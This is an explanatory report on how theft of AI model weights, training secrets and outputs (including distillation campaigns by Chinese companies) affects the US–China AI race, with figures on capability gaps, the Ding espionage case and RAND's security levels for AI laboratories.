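# How the theft of AI models changes the race between great powers

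## The United States, China and the gap between their AI models

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. American companies have led so far, with Chinese companies some months behind. Because a finished AI model is a computer file, the country that is behind could catch up by copying its rival's model instead of building an equal one. Such a theft could suddenly shrink the lead. The risk of theft could also change how both governments behave, since a government that expects to lose its lead to spies may race harder or may see less point in racing.

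A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The leader is the state with the more capable models, and the follower is the state behind it. The gap is how many months the follower's best model is behind the leader's.

### Training, running and copying a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its Chinese counterparts, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the program text. The program predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and a correction rule adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the answers and reward correct ones. After that, the weights stay fixed.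 To run the model, someone loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and puts a user's text through the same arithmetic, one token at a time.

Training a model and running it both need compute (chips and processing time), but in very different amounts. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model from 2025, has 235 billion weights, of which about 22 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training the model took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per active weight per token, or 4.4 × 10¹⁰ here. Training therefore took as much arithmetic as generating about 100 trillion tokens, and anyone who copies the weights can skip that training and needs compute only to run the model.

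American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to train a model around the end of 2024, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* from 80,000 Hours, and training runs have grown a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, was about 24 times as large as the one for GPT-4 in 2023, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. The resulting file is small by comparison. At one byte per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up about 235 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

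Copying a model is routine where the owner allows it. Many developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, describes one such download by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI took the weights from a public website, loaded them onto its own cloud servers and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests. Getting the best from a model can also take knowledge that is not in the weights. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems, and without it scores on those tests were 5 to 10 percent lower.

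The leading American laboratories mostly keep their weights closed. They run the models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. As the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, publishing the weights permanently ends that control, because anyone can then share copies, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. A laboratory could not recall a stolen closed model either, but the thief might be the only outsider who has it.

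### What the race is for

The American and Chinese governments do not agree on a finishing line for the AI race. In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, with the stated goal of global dominance in AI. The White House expects the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, concluded that "every month counts".

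In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which means competing at the frontier. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, however, focuses mostly on use, with a target of more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Many observers conclude that China cares more about spreading good-enough AI through its economy than about owning the single best system. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, is wary of the arguments people base on that view. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that Americans often mistake an ambition in a central policy document for an achievement, then treat it as a reason why the United States must not slow down.

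The adoption view affects how much a stolen model is worth. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals can already use the models its own companies give away. A government that wants the most capable system, for cyber operations or to speed up AI research, has far more reason to steal. A government can have both aims, and China's companies are plainly trying to build frontier models, so it would be rash to assume that Beijing has no use for the best American weights.

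In the United States, the debate over the length of the lead has become a debate over how much the country can deliberately limit how fast or how far it develops AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the American laboratory Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable slowing down, none had a clear answer.

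### How many months

To express a gap in months, testers score many models on the same tasks and look for the date when the leader's best model was about as good as the follower's best is now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, a single score that it fits to results from many benchmarks (standard tests). CAISI fits its own score across five fields, from mathematics to software. AISI has published a comparison for cyber skills only, and in October 2026 a cyber version of Epoch AI's index appeared in its *Open-weight models* series.

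| Source | Comparison | Period or release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American model, general ability | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open against best closed model, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
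| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against earlier American models, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open against closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Only the first row directly compares the two countries' best models over several years, and its data end in December 2025. The table's lowest figure, four months, depends partly on a generous rule. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model must actually score higher, the average rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). By score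 alone, Kimi was about five to eight months behind the American models.

The choice of tests matters even more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported results that put its V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on a set of tests that it had chosen in advance and that included some no outside developer could have trained for. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, it scored 44 against 78. DeepSeek's own technical paper gives a longer lag than its charts, roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern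 more widely: public benchmarks understated the distance between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI says this is likely because open developers tune their models more to the public tests.

CAISI's scoring gives a sense of what the eight-month gap means in practice. In its statistical model, the chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between the AI model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ, as p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

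Percentage gaps in scores can mislead in the other direction, by making a lag look small. China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But readers can infer little about a lag in time from a gap in points. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores only 21 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026, despite three years of very fast progress between them.

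Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, produced the sharpest disagreement. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reported that it had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 40 percent lower cost on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between rival answers. A week later, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of its cyber skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exercises in exploiting browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in about 20. These results are preliminary and cover only cyber skills, which both states' militaries and spies care about, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that America's lead has vanished.

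It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its later figure of 4 to 7 months meant the followers had gained ground. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump that American ones made in April 2026. Later signs favour the United States. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington cuts off access to rented chips and American companies guard their models' outputs more closely. On a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model then scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although the firm had just changed its method.

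Several of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Chinese companies keep some models closed, including Alibaba's largest, and for much of 2023 and 2024 the best open models came from Meta, an American company. In 2026 the best open models have mostly been Chinese, so the two comparisons are now more alike.

The more serious problem is that every figure in the table is based on models outsiders can test. Laboratories also hold models they have not released, for safety or commercial reasons, and American laboratories seem to hold theirs longer. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, since Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. This is one analyst's judgement, and it would put the real gap at around nine months. This larger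 gap is the one that matters for theft, because a spy inside a laboratory's network can take a model that nobody outside has seen.

### From the gap to theft

A gap of seven to nine months is surprisingly small given the difference in resources. The top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, according to an estimate that ChinaTalk uses from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than Z.ai and its Chinese rival MiniMax together. Chinese engineers are good at economising, but ChinaTalk doubts that this does much to explain why the gap is so small, since American laboratories can run more experiments and learn from Chinese inventions too.

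Some of China's capability therefore probably comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), Tilmanr (a pseudonym) and Joachim Schaeffer distinguish what China produces at home with its own chips, data and talent from what it gains through smuggled chips, purchased training material, espionage, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The measured gap already reflects whatever China has gained by these routes, and a successful theft of frontier weights would add to those gains.

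Either country can steal the other's models, since both run large intelligence services with long experience of breaking into foreign networks. Most writing on the subject assumes China would be the thief because the better models are American and many Chinese weights are free to download. American agencies still have reasons to break into Chinese laboratories, such as learning how close China is, seeing what it has not released, or copying a method that saves compute. If China took the lead, the United States would have the stronger motive to steal.

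The argument that theft changes the race consists of four linked claims. The first is that a foreign state can get at what a leading laboratory holds. The second is that what it takes closes much of the gap, which is doubtful if the thief lacks the chips to run a stolen model widely. The third is that the victim discovers or suspects the theft and responds by tightening security, retaliating or moving faster. The fourth is that all of this changes what each government expects to gain from restraint, alone or by agreement. There is less evidence for the later claims. American companies have documented large-scale copying of their models' outputs, but theft of model weights is widely feared and rarely documented, and the effect on restraint has to be inferred from formal models, older cases of espionage and scenarios.

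## What one state can take from another's AI laboratories

A state that wants to catch up can take a rival laboratory's weights, its training secrets or its models' outputs. The weights give the state a working copy of one model. Training secrets, which are the unpublished methods, code and know-how a laboratory uses to build its models, help the state build its next model. Outputs, which are the answers a model gives to anyone who can send it questions, are material for improving a model the state already has. Nothing goes missing in any of these cases, so the laboratory has to detect the act of copying.

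### Weights

The weights are stored on the laboratory's own servers and often on those of cloud companies that run the model for customers. A thief has to break into one of these systems or recruit someone with access. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted 38 kinds of attack, from simple tricks played on employees to a military takeover. It estimated that the chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software around a model was below 20 percent for an amateur and above 80 percent for the best-equipped states.

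A thief with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without the owner's controls and train it further. A paying customer usually sees only the words the model produces, but the thief can also see the probability the model assigned to every other word and read any reasoning the owner hides. A stolen model is therefore a better source of training material than a subscription to it.

Selling access to a stolen model is a less likely motive for theft. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quickly written post, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that performs unusually well for its price.

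The stolen file shows the model's size and structure. It does not contain the training data, the code that prepared the data, the laboratory's own prompts and tools, or any record of failed experiments. The copy also falls behind as the laboratory releases better models, unless the thief knows how to improve it.

A laboratory might notice a theft of weights if a very large file leaves its network or someone opens a system they do not normally use. A patient thief can make the theft harder to notice by sending the file out in small pieces.

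No government or laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The recent warnings are about weak defences. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, but the article mentions no theft. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim may not know about it or may keep quiet, as OpenAI did after a smaller breach in 2023.

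### Training secrets

Training secrets are spread across documents, code, internal discussions and the memories of staff, so a thief can steal them without reaching the well-guarded servers that hold the weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's designs from a forum where employees discussed new technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reports that executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, and the story came out more than a year after the breach. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

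The US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, produced a much fuller record. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it seem he was at the office.

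The files that a former Google engineer stole described how the company builds the supercomputers on which it trains and runs its models. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom network card, but no model weights. Prosecutors put the total at more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

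In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. He also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding for the trade-secret thefts to one day less than a year in prison, more than the recommended maximum of six months. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

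The case is good evidence that one employee can copy secrets from a leading AI company for months, but it does little to show that the Chinese state obtained them. Ding's lawyers said that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material. According to Infobae, they also argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of it. The jury rejected the defence, but this kind of theft is hard to detect because engineers have access to internal documents for their jobs, and copying them can look like ordinary work.

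Training secrets can be worth more than the weights to a state that has plenty of chips and engineers, because the same methods can help it build several generations of models and avoid repeating expensive failures. A state that lacks the chips gets much less from Google's supercomputer designs. The secrets also lose value as the laboratory changes its methods or as others discover them independently.

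### Outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker model to predict the answers word by word, as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. The developer selects which skills to teach by choosing the prompts. For example, a developer might train the weaker model on answers to thousands of programming problems to improve its programming.

Developers can use a stronger model for more than copying its finished answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also describes developers who have the stronger model write out its reasoning, clean errors from their training data and grade their own model's work. Grading is valuable for complicated tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being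 translated into another programming language.

Distillation gives the developer a better version of its own model, though it may still be weaker than the model it learned from. How much it can learn depends on its size and earlier training. Distillation works only on models that a laboratory lets people use. It saves the developer some compute because the American company's chips produce the answers used for training.

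A laboratory can detect distillation more easily than other copying, because every prompt has to reach the model. Finding out who sent the prompts is harder, because Chinese developers can buy access from "transfer stations", businesses that resell American models and disguise where the requests come from. CNAS found one reseller of Claude, Anthropic's model, with more than 50,000 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms. Anthropic may also miss a campaign run through Amazon's cloud, because Amazon promises customers who use Claude there that it will not share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer.

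Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. A single prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full, could look harmless. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

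The requests also show what the companies wanted. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already given, to grade answers against a set of criteria, and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

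OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had used third-party services to get around OpenAI's regional restrictions, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to Fox News.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 and that distillation was the core of how they developed AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million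 because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of saying that Beijing ordered them.

Two days later Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, about nine times the total in its February report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 800 per account. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its replies as training data. These requests are harder to detect than artificial prompts because the questions come from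 real users.

| Company | Alleged volume | What it wanted | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude | Reasoning, grading, replies that pass censorship | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges with Claude | Coding agents and use of tools | Anthropic, February 2026 |
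| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges with Claude | Improvements to its Qwen models | The Straits Times, September 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | Help Net Security, on the advisory |
| StepFun | No figure reported | Reasoning and coding | The Next Web, on the advisory |

These totals are easy to overinterpret. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model, and CNAS says that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is only roughly one order of magnitude.

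The companies also took unequal shares. If their exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 contained only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 set, while MiniMax's contained more than 100 billion. These figures cover only the exchanges that Anthropic detected and disclosed, and the advisory says that DeepSeek also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic said it identified the companies by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, tracing accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. Press accounts of the advisory describe the models each company used, the ways it hid its traffic, and the warning signs for other laboratories, such as accounts that run without a break.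 They do not describe any logs that an independent analyst could examine.

The accusers have something to gain, too, since Anthropic argues that distillation is a reason for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But three competing American companies have reported much the same behaviour, and there is some confirmation from China. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Large-scale distillation seems very likely to have taken place, but accounts of the exact volumes and each company's part rely mostly on claims by the American companies and agencies.

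### Is distillation theft?

American officials and many analysts treat the campaigns as theft or attack. The agencies' advisory called them "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Uren writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that Chinese laboratories use distillation to "steal" the capabilities of American models. CNAS prefers the term "adversarial distillation", which it defines as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or of companies under its jurisdiction. By this definition, whether distillation is adversarial depends on who uses it and how they got access.

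China's commerce ministry replied the day after the advisory. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as neutral in itself and "a common practice" among AI companies everywhere, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies have reported distilling Chinese models. In the longer version of the statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also said that some American companies abuse their market power by putting overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms into their user agreements.

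The ministry is right that distillation is common. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in testimony that it is "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its fast Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The charge of a double standard is weaker, at least where the Chinese models are open, because a company that publishes its weights for others to build on has agreed to a good deal of copying, which Anthropic has not. The charge is stronger when applied to how American companies gathered their own training data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission.

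Much of the disagreement comes from treating two complaints as one. The first is about how the Chinese companies got access. CNAS argues that using false credentials may amount to wire fraud and may break American computer-crime law, whatever the user does with the answers. The second is about training a competing model on answers the user has paid for, which is mainly a dispute over contract terms. The ministry's objection to those terms is at least relevant to this second complaint. Anthropic based its accusation on violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, though it also called the campaigns "attacks".

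In the documented cases, Chinese companies obtained a large collection of answers from American models and perhaps a better model of their own. "Theft" is a fair word for some of the methods, but it can wrongly suggest that the companies have the American model files themselves. CNAS treats espionage and distillation as separate Chinese strategies, and it notes that distillation campaigns abuse a commercial service rather than break into a network.

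### Some hard cases

An engineer who moves to another laboratory brings years of experience, including knowledge of what did not work. If the new employer is in a rival state, that state may gain some of the knowledge it would get from stolen documents, even though the engineer may have done nothing wrong. Ding's crime was to take confidential files, and he could have founded a company in China without them. The line between experience and theft is hard to draw when someone remembers a secret and never writes it down. American laboratories cannot solve the problem by refusing to hire foreigners. Federal and California law forbids OpenAI to reject people because of their nationality, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and policy researchers warn that excluding foreign talent could seriously slow American AI. Lawful moves can also narrow the gap between states, so anyone measuring the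 effect of theft should count them separately.

A ban on direct access to a model cannot stop second-hand copying once someone has published the weights of a distilled copy. Suppose that one Chinese company trains a model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's wishes and publishes the weights. A second company then distils this model, as the licence allows. Some of what it gains may have come from Claude, but it falls outside CNAS's definition because it never opened a fraudulent account or sent Claude a prompt. American companies also distil Chinese models, so some of them may be recovering abilities that first came from an American laboratory.

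It is also hard to say when copying by companies becomes copying by a state. According to CyberScoop, the American agencies say that Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it. CNAS suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because the three companies in Anthropic's February report used similar methods. A simpler possible explanation is that the companies bought access from the same kind of reseller, which would tend to leave the same traces. CNAS also notes that some resellers send their traffic through state-linked Chinese telecom companies, which must by law cooperate with the security services. The government could learn about the copying this way, but that is not evidence that it ordered the copying.

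Whether the Chinese state orders the theft or only tolerates it may not matter much for the balance between the two countries, because the state can use the improved models either way. CNAS reports that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's AI. The difference matters a great deal for blame, as Ding's partial acquittal suggests. Prosecutors could show that he took the files and hoped to profit from Chinese support for AI, including a government talent programme he applied to, but they could not prove that he meant the theft to benefit the Chinese government.

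## How well leading laboratories are protected against foreign states

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for AI laboratories, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a laboratory can probably stop from stealing its model weights. For each level, the report lists the minimum measures RAND thinks a laboratory needs.

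### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Access controls, regular software updates, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, tools that let staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
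| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, extremely reliable suppliers, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 has no measures against threats from the laboratory's own staff, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds them. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software to protect the most critical points and relies on hardware instead.

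One protection is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days, even if an intruder controlled all the software. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of answers per second. A busier service needs a higher limit, which also makes theft faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

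SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by states, but they differ in how much the state wants the model. SL4 covers operations that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the few to which it gives the highest priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state that expected AI to decide its future power would presumably make a leading laboratory one of its top priorities, so even SL4 might not be enough. RAND concluded in 2024 that no laboratory could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

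The upper security levels are also the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system would seriously hinder a state operation given top priority.

The scale is old by the standards of AI but is still the usual measure. Thiergart and colleagues work for a non-profit task force that takes its name and its goal from the fifth level. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the scale to training secrets, which a person can give away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. A laboratory's level for its weights is therefore a poor guide to how well it protects its methods. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so placing a laboratory on the scale is a matter of judgement.

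### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

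Anthropic's own account agrees and is better evidence, since the company had little to gain by admitting weakness. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its protections are meant to guard against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of unknown software flaws. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, adds that Anthropic believes no frontier developer is protected against this second group. Anthropic has authoritative knowledge only of its own security, but its exclusion of sophisticated insiders is consistent with the "just below" in the Financial Times, because SL3 covers insider threats.

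Anthropic's risk report lists ten protections for the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and an approved list of programs that can run. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them. That may be sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the protections work.

The report also describes a smaller failure, in which contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, though they did not get its weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026, but it learned from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters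 off*. The incident shows that intruders can gain access through a laboratory's suppliers, and that a quick response depends on detecting the breach.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to be safe from states. In their replies in Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, Anthropic accepted that it must invest more against advanced state threats and said that protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security that needs public and private cooperation. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI. It had already tightened its rules by July 2025, when The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* described internal systems that stay offline unless someone approves a connection, biometric checks, and limits that let staff see only the projects they are cleared for.

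On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in one click. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that the companies did not immediately comment. Their answers could show how often attackers try, but would leave out any attempts the companies missed.

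There is much less public information about Chinese laboratories. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek's employees must hand in their passports and that Beijing has advised AI specialists not to visit the United States. These rules make it harder for foreign intelligence services to recruit staff but do not protect the laboratories' networks. American agencies have the means to attack them. RAND cites press reports that these agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

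### What stronger security costs

AI research depends on trying many things quickly. A researcher has an idea, downloads some code, runs an experiment on a large cluster and discusses the result with colleagues. Strong security slows almost every one of these steps.

In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the most sensitive work happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in still more isolated enclaves, where a program can run only after someone has tested and signed it. New training data waits in a separate area for automatic checks and human review, in case an attacker has planted something in it. Under RAND's SL5, if a model that customers depend on breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if that prolongs the outage.

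Isolation can also restrict how a laboratory trains its models. Each enclave has to be in one building, and any transfer above its data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. When companies spread a training run across several sites, those sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may become infeasible, but speculate that some kinds could work with one exchange of disks a day.

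Cutting the number of people with access to the weights causes a different kind of delay. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible, since many researchers need to work with the model. Better tools would ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run and study the model without being able to copy its weights.

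Stricter supply chains mean fewer suppliers and longer waits. The task force wants chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. Current commercial chips do only part of this, and their makers do not promise protection against physical attack. New security features take years to design, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to press chip makers now.

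Suppose that strict security slowed the leader's progress by a tenth, so that the follower gained about 1.2 months a year. If the lead were eight months and a theft would erase all of it, the security measures would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points to make up for the lost time. The reduction would have to be larger if a theft closed only part of the gap. This rough calculation leaves out other reasons to guard the weights, such as keeping them from terrorists, but it explains why a laboratory in a close race might hesitate to adopt strict security.

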